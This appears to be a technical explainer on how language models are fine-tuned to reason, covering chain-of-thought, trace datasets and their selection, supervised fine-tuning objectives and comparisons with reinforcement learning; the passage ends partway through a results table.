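# Fine-tuning language models to reason: training data, objectives, and the match between training and use

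## What is added to a next-token predictor

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text. Since late 2024, most have then trained it further to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the result is called a reasoning model. This further training is short compared with the original training, but reasoning models solve around three quarters of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, where earlier models solved about a tenth.

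### Tokens and prediction

Tokens are pieces of text, such as whole words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. A fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen3 tokenizer starts from single bytes and joins pairs that often occur together into longer units. The resulting vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

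In pre-training, the model produces a probability for every entry in the vocabulary at each position in a text. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to make small is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. A confident wrong prediction adds a great deal to this sum and a confident right one adds almost nothing. Qwen3 went through about 36 trillion tokens in this way, in 119 languages.

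Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model given an exam question may answer it or write a second exam question, since both continuations are common in its training text.

### What written steps do

The form of a model's answer matters a great deal for arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model, for example, how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. Before the question they placed a solved example about a man with some tennis balls. When the example gave only its result, the model answered 27. When the example worked through its sum first, the same model with the same weights did likewise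 for the apples: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting, and the reasoning written before the final answer is called a trace. Eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps. On problems that need only one operation, the gain was tiny or negative.

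Writing out steps helps partly because it allows more computation. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of these models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers; Qwen3-32B has 64. If the model must answer immediately, the whole chain of dependent operations has to fit within that stack, whether the question is 3 + 6 or a twenty-step proof. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so the top layer's result can reach the bottom layer only after being reduced to one written token from the model's vocabulary. Each written token allows another pass through all 64 layers, so a trace of 500 tokens allows roughly 32,000 layers of dependent work.

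Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned this intuition into theorems. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems within reach of very shallow circuits (the class TC⁰). Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, that rules out tasks as plain as simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, or deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a directed graph. The number of intermediate tokens then decides how much is gained:

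- If it grows with the logarithm of the input's length, almost nothing.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine.
- If it grows polynomially, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a companion result for circuits of logic gates. With T steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a boolean circuit of size T computes. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist for somewhat idealised transformers, but not that training finds them.

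Extra forward passes do not help on their own either. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required. It scored about the same as when it answered directly, and putting the reasoning after the answer also gave no gain. So in a model not trained to compute over dots, the extra tokens have to carry information and come before the answer to help.

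Reasoning steps carry intermediate results, at least in arithmetic. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on long multiplication. The model was nearly perfect when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle at three digits by three and failed completely on larger numbers. Accuracy held up when they deleted every word from the training traces, leaving only numbers and symbols. They also changed values stored in the traces. In one case they altered a carry from 2 to 4, and the model went on to write 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if someone overwrote one of its variables. The match with a program was imperfect, because when one factor was 1, the model sometimes copied the other number and ignored the altered carry. A value can therefore appear in the trace without the model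 using it.

### From prompting to training

A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the user has to supply the worked examples every time, and results vary with the wording. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give this instability as a reason researchers began training models on traces. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, dates the start of this work to methods from 2022 and 2023 such as STaR, which used known correct answers to encourage a model's own reasoning. He says these methods either did not scale or improved mathematical skill while weakening all other skills.

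The first turning point was o1, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question American competition for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, and also rose with the time the model spent on its trace. The announcement did not include the algorithm or the data. OpenAI also showed users summaries instead of the raw traces, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it wanted to monitor traces that it had not trained to look acceptable.

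Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model with its weights and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained one variant, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no worked examples. Other developers could now copy the approach, and they did. Lambert's table of notable reasoning-model reports from 2025 has 26 entries. To explain the timing, he cites several groups' experience suggesting that base models from before about 2024 were too weak for this kind of training to work.

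### The stages of training

A reasoning model today usually comes out of some selection from the following stages.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trillions of tokens of general text | A base model |
| Mid-training (optional) | The base model and a smaller, more specialised mix of text, often with mathematics, code and traces | A base model better prepared for reasoning |
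| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Problems paired with example responses, each a trace followed by an answer | A model that responds in the form of the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems with a means of scoring the responses, but no example responses | A model whose successful kinds of attempt have become more probable |
| Distillation | A strong model, the teacher, and a usually smaller student | A student that imitates the teacher's responses or its token probabilities |

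Mid-training is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and loosely defines it as any intermediate phase that is longer than fine-tuning, shorter than pre-training, and still mixes in general text.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public record of the whole sequence. The team released the data and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training used another 100 billion, in which the team deliberately included instructions and thinking traces. The team then trained on long documents so that the model could handle about 65,000 tokens of text, because reasoning traces can be long. Finally, they used SFT on traces, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement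 learning, in that order.

For the version with 32 billion parameters, producing the base model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine. After a later extension of the reinforcement learning, the finished reasoning model solved 80.6% of the 2024 AIME, against 4.6% for the institute's previous chat model of the same size. Part of that gap comes from the new base model, which was better and whose mid-training data already included traces. The same complication affects many recent models, because their base models have often been trained on more than the ordinary text that the term "base model" suggests.

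Developers also reorder the stages and repeat them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a common pattern in which a model first learns the form of a response by imitation, then improves its judgment through reinforcement. The largest developers repeat this cycle. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with SFT on a few thousand examples, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on a set that included the model's best outputs so far, then reinforcement learning again. Other projects skip reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists several open models trained only by SFT on a teacher's traces, using from about 10,000 to more than a million examples, and others made by merging the weights of existing models.

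### Policy, rollout and verifier

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. For a reasoning model, y consists of a trace followed by an answer. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer, or a single step, counts as correct.

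Lambert's example is the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A rollout lists the eight primes, adds them and puts 77 in a box, a typesetting convention that makes the final answer easy to find. The verifier is a few lines of code that extract the boxed answer and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the model's code on test cases. These verifiers do not check the trace, so a rollout with two addition errors that cancel out would earn the same reward as one with no errors.

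### The frame around a problem

In both training and use, software wraps each problem in a template that marks where each speaker's words begin and end before the model receives it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) prints the text that Qwen3 receives when a user asks for a poem. The table shows that text piece by piece, with the special tokens described in words.

| Order | Text | Source |
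|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break | Template |
| 2 | Write a poem about the ocean. | User |
| 3 | A marker that closes the turn, a line break | Template |
| 4 | A marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant", a line break | Template |
| 5 | Only when thinking is switched off: an opening thinking tag, blank space, a closing thinking tag, blank space | Template |

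The model's output starts where this text stops. With thinking switched on, the model writes the opening tag, a trace, the closing tag and then the poem. With thinking switched off, the text already contains a finished but empty trace, so the natural continuation is the poem. The user's message is identical in both cases. A few tokens at the end determine whether the model reasons in writing, because the Qwen team put the same empty block into its training examples for direct answers. Those tokens would not have such a reliable effect on a base model that had never seen the tags.

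A problem's frame is everything that surrounds it: the template and tags, the switch between modes, any system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the conversation), earlier turns, and the response length limit. Frames differ considerably between models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems placed inside a short paragraph of plain English that describes an assistant who reasons first and then answers.

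Training a model to reason therefore raises three questions. The first is what the model learns from the data, since it might learn a method of solving problems from example traces or only learn to imitate how one looks. The second is what the objectives reward, when the verifier checks the last line and the training algorithm changes the probability of every line before it. The third is whether training matches use, because the model learned to reason in a particular format and users may well present their problems in a different one.

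## Where reasoning training data comes from and how it is selected

A training set for reasoning is a file of records, and each record holds one attempt at one problem. The sum of the primes below 20, from the previous section, would appear in such a file roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem | What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20? |
| Trace | The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Adding them in order gives 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58, 77. |
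| Answer | 77 |
| Verifier result | Accepted: the boxed number equals the reference answer |
| Source | Problem from a contest archive, trace by DeepSeek-R1 |

During supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the problem and learns to predict the trace and the answer, token by token. Developers use the verifier result and the source, which are not given to the model, to decide which records to keep and later to work out why a training run helped.

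*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 150 studies and system reports and found this record-keeping weak. Many public releases omit which checker accepted the answers or how the developers looked for leaked test questions. When a model improves, outsiders often can't tell whether the problems, the traces, the checker or the training algorithm caused the improvement. The problem is worse for agents, meaning models that act through tools or websites. Developers tend to reduce an agent's record to the steps that succeeded, which removes the failed actions and recoveries that another model could have learned from.

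### Who writes the traces

Few of the many problems with known answers come with reasoning traces. People can write traces, but this is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *STaR* that earlier work had needed many thousands of hand-written explanations, which nobody could produce for every new kind of problem. A program can instead generate traces by filling in templates, but only where someone already knows a general method for solving the problem, as with long addition.

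Human-written traces are not reliably better, either. Zelikman and colleagues showed crowdworkers several explanations of the same commonsense answers, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanations to those written by people. The team thought this showed how hard it is to get people to write good explanations, and did not claim that the model's explanations were at a human level.

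Their own method has the model write its traces itself. It needs a large set of problems with answers and about ten worked examples.

1. Place the worked examples before each problem and have the model write a trace and an answer.
2. Keep the record if the answer is correct.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a trace again. If the new trace ends in the correct answer, delete the hint and keep the record.
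4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Start again with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

Without the hints, a problem that the model fails adds no training data, and the loop stalls once the model has learned from all the problems it can solve. But the hints produce records that read as though the model reached the answer by reasoning, when it was given the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

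Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. Accuracy was much lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where STaR reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone, and hints added almost nothing. GPT-J had produced usable traces for only 28.7% of the training problems.

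The filter in step 2 approximates a standard rule from reinforcement learning. Write xᵢ for a problem, yᵢ for its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ for the trace and answer that the model produces. To raise the expected number of correct answers J, the rule changes the weights in the direction

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts add nothing to the sum, just as STaR excludes them from its fine-tuning data. Training on a correct attempt makes its whole trace more probable, including any bad steps.

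Traces with bad steps still get into the training data, because a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Some recurring traces consisted only of a claim that the answer must have a certain property and a claim that one option had it, with no explanation. Sampling with more randomness, to collect more successes, increased the number of correct answers with wrong reasoning, and the model's written-out additions became nonsense. The loop also needs a model that already has some ability at the task. It failed to get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

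When a stronger model supplies the reasoning traces, the student doesn't have to solve the training problems itself. After training R1, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples and used them to train smaller models by supervised fine-tuning alone. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. DeepSeek released the weights of the small models but not the examples, so other groups collected their own traces from R1, which, unlike o1, displays its full trace.

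### From a pool of problems to a training set

Most developers choose their problems by rule of thumb. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested these rules in more than 1,000 experiments. In each one, they changed a single step of the process, produced 31,600 records, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. R1 generated the reasoning traces except in experiments that compared teacher models.

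The source of the questions made a large difference. Among 27 sources of programming questions, training on the best gave a score of 27.5 on the programming benchmarks, and training on the worst gave 7.0. Whether a person had written the questions mattered little. Training on math questions written by a language model gave a score of 58.8 on the math benchmarks, and training on questions gathered from human competitions and websites gave 58.5. Adding sources for variety lowered scores, as the table shows.

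| Decision | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of programming questions | Best two | 41.3 |
| | Best sixteen | 36.4 |
| Traces per science question | Sixteen | 36.2 |
| | One | 35.0 |
| Selection of math answers | At random | 41.6 |
| | Only those a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 |
| Teacher for math | QwQ-32B | 44.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 |

Scores are comparable only within a decision, since each experiment trained on a single subject. The standard errors are about half a point, so the result for science questions is close to noise. Still, with the number of records fixed, the model learned at least as much from about 2,000 questions with sixteen traces each as from 31,600 questions with one trace each. This makes it much easier to expand a good set of questions into a larger dataset.

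Next, developers remove problems that overlap with the benchmarks, a step called decontamination, because a model trained on a test question may recall the answer instead of working it out. Guha and colleagues discarded a training problem if it shared any run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if the two texts were at least 75% similar. They measured similarity as the length of the texts' longest common subsequence of characters divided by the length of the longer text. To test the rule, they mixed 3,092 copies of test questions, some verbatim and others with synonyms, altered numbers or reshuffled sentences, into 3,000 questions they had written from scratch. The rule missed 12 of the copies and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the original questions.

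If the base model was trained on the benchmark during pre-training, removing benchmark problems from the fine-tuning data cannot undo that, and neither can anything else done during fine-tuning. Some researchers therefore use programs to generate new puzzles instead of relying on public tests.

No answer verifier is perfect. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that rule-based checkers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and that superficial cues can bias a model used as a judge.

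In *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from Wikipedia tables and checked each answer by calculating it in two independent ways. A language model wrote a question about each table, such as which right-arm fast bowler took the most wickets at the 2023 Cricket World Cup, and a database query to answer it. A model then wrote a separate Python program for the same question, and the team kept the record only if both results agreed. They obtained 1,172 records from 6,614 pages. When they reviewed 250 of the harder records by hand, they still had to discard 22 and correct 19.

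Filtering answers may be unnecessary when the teacher is strong. Guha and colleagues tried several filtering methods and dropped the step from their final recipe because none clearly beat keeping everything. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept wrong answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final set correct. These results seem at odds with STaR, which relied entirely on filtering. But a wrong trace from GPT-J, the model STaR used, is often nonsense, while one from R1 may contain pages of sound mathematics and a single mistake. A correctness filter also removes hard problems first, because the teacher gets those wrong, and hard problems turn out to be worth keeping.

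### Difficult for whom?

Suppose three models each attempt the same problem eight times. The weakest never solves it, the next solves it three times, and the strongest solves it every time. If the models learn from their own attempts, the middle one gains the most, because the weakest has no correct trace to keep and the strongest can already solve the problem. Difficulty therefore depends on both the problem and the model, and a dataset filtered for one model can be useless for another.

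Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight attempts, which would make the problem look impossible. The result also depends on the prompt, the randomness of sampling and the length limit. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore want developers to report the date, the model and the number of attempts with each difficulty measurement.

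A problem that the student fails in all 8 attempts can still be useful when a teacher supplies the solution, because the student could not have found that solution itself. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only problems that neither Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nor Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved, and set no upper limit on difficulty. Other methods described by Yu and colleagues discard problems that are far beyond the student's ability. Which policy works better probably depends on whether the student can follow the teacher's solution.

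Even crude measures of difficulty help in selecting training questions. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how hard each programming question was, and kept the hardest. For math and science, they had a model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, the best filter added about 6 points for programming and 4 for math. Common filters for pre-training text, such as classifiers trained to recognise good documents, did worse.

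Choosing hard problems is different from presenting problems in order of difficulty. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested whether order matters, using generated word problems and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where the number of reasoning steps or characters determines the difficulty exactly. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones. No schedule consistently beat random order in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For instance, after reinforcement learning on problems with up to five steps, Llama-3.2-1B solved 27% of problems with eleven or more steps when trained in random order and 28% when trained from easy to hard. The results might differ for larger models and messier problems, but anyone who sorts training data by difficulty now needs evidence that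 it helps.

### When a thousand examples are enough

The final OpenThoughts dataset has 1.2 million records, and accuracy kept rising as the dataset grew to that size. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 53% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Yet Muennighoff and colleagues had achieved good results with only 1,000 records. They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and used a Gemini model from Google to write the traces. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581, and removing those that either of two Qwen models could solve left 24,496. From these they selected 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces.

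Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%, before any intervention in how long the model reasons. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave 36.7%. Training on the full pool gave 53.3% but took more than fifty times the computation. The benchmark has only 30 problems, drawn from that year's two exams, so the gap between the careful selection and the random one is four problems. The 95% interval for the full pool's advantage over the small set runs from −13 to +20 points. The comparison shows that 1,000 well-chosen examples can raise the score substantially, but it cannot show that the other 58,000 are worthless.

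*LIMO* (2025) introduced a similar set of about 1,000 hard, hand-picked problems. The usual explanation for both results is that the base model had already been trained on a vast amount of reasoning in pre-training, so a few examples were enough to bring out its ability to reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues add that a small set therefore works only if the model can already perform the needed skill some of the time.

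Two comparisons support this. Bespoke Labs fine-tuned models of two sizes on about 17,000 traces from R1. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 63.3% of the 2024 AIME, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.3%. The OpenThoughts model, also with 7 billion parameters, reached 69.0%, but its developers used 1.2 million records, a better teacher and better problems. So a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to solve these problems, but 17,000 examples weren't enough.

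Models of similar size can score very differently after training on the same data. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same R1 traces for about 500,000 math problems. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen model scored 52.1% and the slightly larger Llama model 20.1%. The two models differ in architecture, tokenizer and pre-training data, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. It does show that no fixed number of examples is enough for every model of a given size.

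### Traces that branch and traces that deduce

A weaker problem-solver can be the better teacher. In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored 8 points higher on one science benchmark and 23 higher on another. Li, Xi and colleagues offered a partial explanation in April 2026. They had two teachers solve the same 500,000 problems: R1-0528, a later version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They kept only traces that reached the correct answer and trained four base models on each teacher's set. The table gives the average score on five math benchmarks.

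| Student | Trained on R1-0528 traces | Trained on gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Neither longer training nor a higher limit on answer length closed the gap. The students actually predicted the R1 traces better. Their average loss per token fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss, because the R1 traces contain more routine text, such as simple sums. This is a reason for caution about a selection method described by Yu and colleagues, in which developers choose the teacher responses to which the student already assigns the highest probability. Such text may be easy to predict because the student has little to learn from it.

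To compare the two teachers, the team had another model label each of their steps as proposing a new approach, deducing something from the current one, checking, or backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. After a proposal, R1's next step was another proposal 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1 often dropped an idea before working it out. The student models learned to do the same, and some returned to dead ends they had already tried.

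Labeling steps gives only weak evidence of cause, so the team also varied the training data. When they trained only on the half of the R1 traces with the lowest share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.4% to 59.6%. Training on the half with the highest share gave 56.2%. Length does not explain the difference, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the score to 54.5%.

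These are the best controls in this part of the literature, and they point to a modest effect. For Qwen3-8B, the filter recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points separating the two teachers, less than half the gap. The gap for the Llama model was 21 points, which suggests that the fit between teacher and student matters too. A model facing a new problem still has to explore, and gpt-oss also proposed new approaches in more than a fifth of its steps.

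### What else a student copies

Besides answers, a student can learn from its teacher how to break a problem down, express doubt, format its work and use tools, as Li, Zhao and colleagues summarise. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the student to predict where a trace ends, so a student whose teacher rechecks everything four times learns to do the same, even on problems that don't call for it. The evidence on the best trace length is mixed. According to Yu and colleagues, several studies found that longer traces teach better, while another found that accuracy rises with length and then falls, with the best length longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

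Do and colleagues matched teacher and student models for style, using traces from gpt-oss-120b to train a smaller gpt-oss model and traces from a Qwen3.5 model to train a smaller Qwen model. With only 922 training records, average accuracy on questions about long documents rose by 6.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. But their follow-up experiments indicated that style had contributed little. They credited the realistic documents and the use of a model to reconstruct each trace from a verified answer, which is similar to STaR's use of hints. One drawback was that the fine-tuned models tended to overthink.

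Some of what a student model inherits from its teacher is harder to detect. The primer cites 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher's traits passed to a student through training data even after the researchers had removed all references to those traits. Traces can also carry private information from the teacher's input into the dataset, and repeated training on model-written text can narrow the range of what later models produce. Checking answers for correctness would not catch these problems, because the answers can all be right.

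## Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning applies the loss from pre-training to the tokens yₜ of a trace and its answer, given a prompt x:

L(θ) = − Σ(t in trace) log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) − Σ(t in answer) log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Neither sum includes the prompt's tokens. Training software masks them, setting their contribution to the loss to zero. In use, the person and the template supply the prompt, so the model never has to write one. Training on prompt tokens would devote part of every update to teaching the model to write exam questions. The probability of every response token still depends on the prompt.

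The formula gives answer tokens no more weight than trace tokens. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter math model on traces from DeepSeek-R1, after which it wrote about 5,000 tokens per response. If 50 of those tokens are the answer, the trace supplies 99% of the terms in the loss, and a wrong final number affects only one or two terms. Yu and colleagues' SFTKey method masks the trace as well, so that long reasoning cannot outweigh the answer in the loss. But then the student gets no direct training in writing the trace, which is usually what the developer wanted it to learn.

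### Which tokens drive the update

Suppose the model gives one token of a training trace a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.01. The first adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to the loss and the second adds −ln 0.01 = 4.605, about 44 times as much. Their effects on the weights differ less. Training raises the score that the network gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.1 for the first token and 0.99 for the second, about ten times as large.

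An unexpected token may be a step that the student has not learned, a quirk of the teacher's wording, or a mistake. Several methods therefore multiply each token's term in the loss by a weight wₜ.

The best known is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The paper rewrites the SFT update as a reinforcement learning update, in which the model samples a response and gets a reward only if it matches the example exactly. In that form, the reward is divided by the probability of the response, so it becomes very large when the model gives the response a low probability. DFT cancels the division by weighting each token by its own probability. In the example above, the pushes become 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01, so the expected token now pushes about nine times as hard as the unexpected one.

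Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with ordinary SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. On the 2024 AIME, ordinary SFT lowered the model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

The quality of the training solutions probably explains some of that difference. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, note that NuminaMath solutions are short and often skip steps. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on such solutions, its score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning instead on a stronger model's solutions to the same questions, also without long traces, raised the score to 82.4%. A method that gives less weight to unexpected tokens should do especially well when many of those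 tokens are bad. But, as Yu and colleagues point out, the student then learns little from facts that are new to it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, took nearly the opposite approach, computing the loss only at positions where the model was most uncertain, meaning it spread its probability over many candidate tokens. Their full method also alternates SFT with reinforcement learning, selects hard problems and freezes some of the weights. It beat earlier combinations of SFT and reinforcement learning with 1.5% of the SFT data that the previous best had used, but the token selection accounts for only part of this result.

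### The teacher's prefixes and the student's own

During SFT, the student predicts each token after a prefix the teacher wrote. In use, it continues from a prefix it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In the record about the primes below 20, the running totals (5, 10, 17, 28 and so on) are all correct, so the student only practises the step that follows a correct total. If it writes 29 instead of 28 in use, it may well add 13 correctly, reach 42, and carry the error through to a final answer of 78.

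SFT shares this weakness with behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a program learns to act by copying recorded experts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how errors compound in both in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Each token becomes part of the prefix for the next one, so a small local change can redirect a long trace (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Post-Training*). If a student had a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of straying from the kind of text it was trained on, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 tokens without straying.

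That calculation overstates the danger, because most departures are harmless rewordings. A trace that contains a mistake and its correction also shows the student how to recover. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained only on the shortest correct paths did not learn to backtrack.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, use token weights to reduce the mismatch. In the token-level version of their method, PEAR, the weight of token t in a trace of T tokens is

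wₜ = γ^(T−t) · Π(j > t) π_student(yⱼ) / π_teacher(yⱼ)

where γ is a discount of at most 1. The product compares how likely the student and the teacher are to write the rest of the trace. Suppose the teacher usually follows token A with B and C, and the student almost never would. Training the student to write A then leads it to a place where the teacher's example no longer helps, so A gets a low weight. A product of thousands of ratios is unstable, and the team limits its size and sometimes computes it over blocks of tokens.

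The benefit of PEAR was measured after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The largest improvement on logic puzzles was for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which solved 38.3% after PEAR and reinforcement learning, against 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same reinforcement learning. With reweighting, the student still trains on the teacher's text. A more direct remedy, covered in a later section, is to have the student write the text and the teacher score it.

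### Does the student memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changing a rule in each. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. Both methods started from the same model and used equal computation.

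| Task under the new rule | Shared start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are accuracy per step. Scores fell sharply after SFT, but the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes is weaker. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. Its score on the new card rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of feedback and by 0.48 points with one.

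Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and found its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" solved 98% of familiar puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4. In a second test, the prompt specified new names but the scorer accepted only the old words. The model solved 93%, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

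So the researchers replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and defined each word in the prompt. They also tried adding reasoning traces. The table shows the Qwen model's results on Sokoban.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
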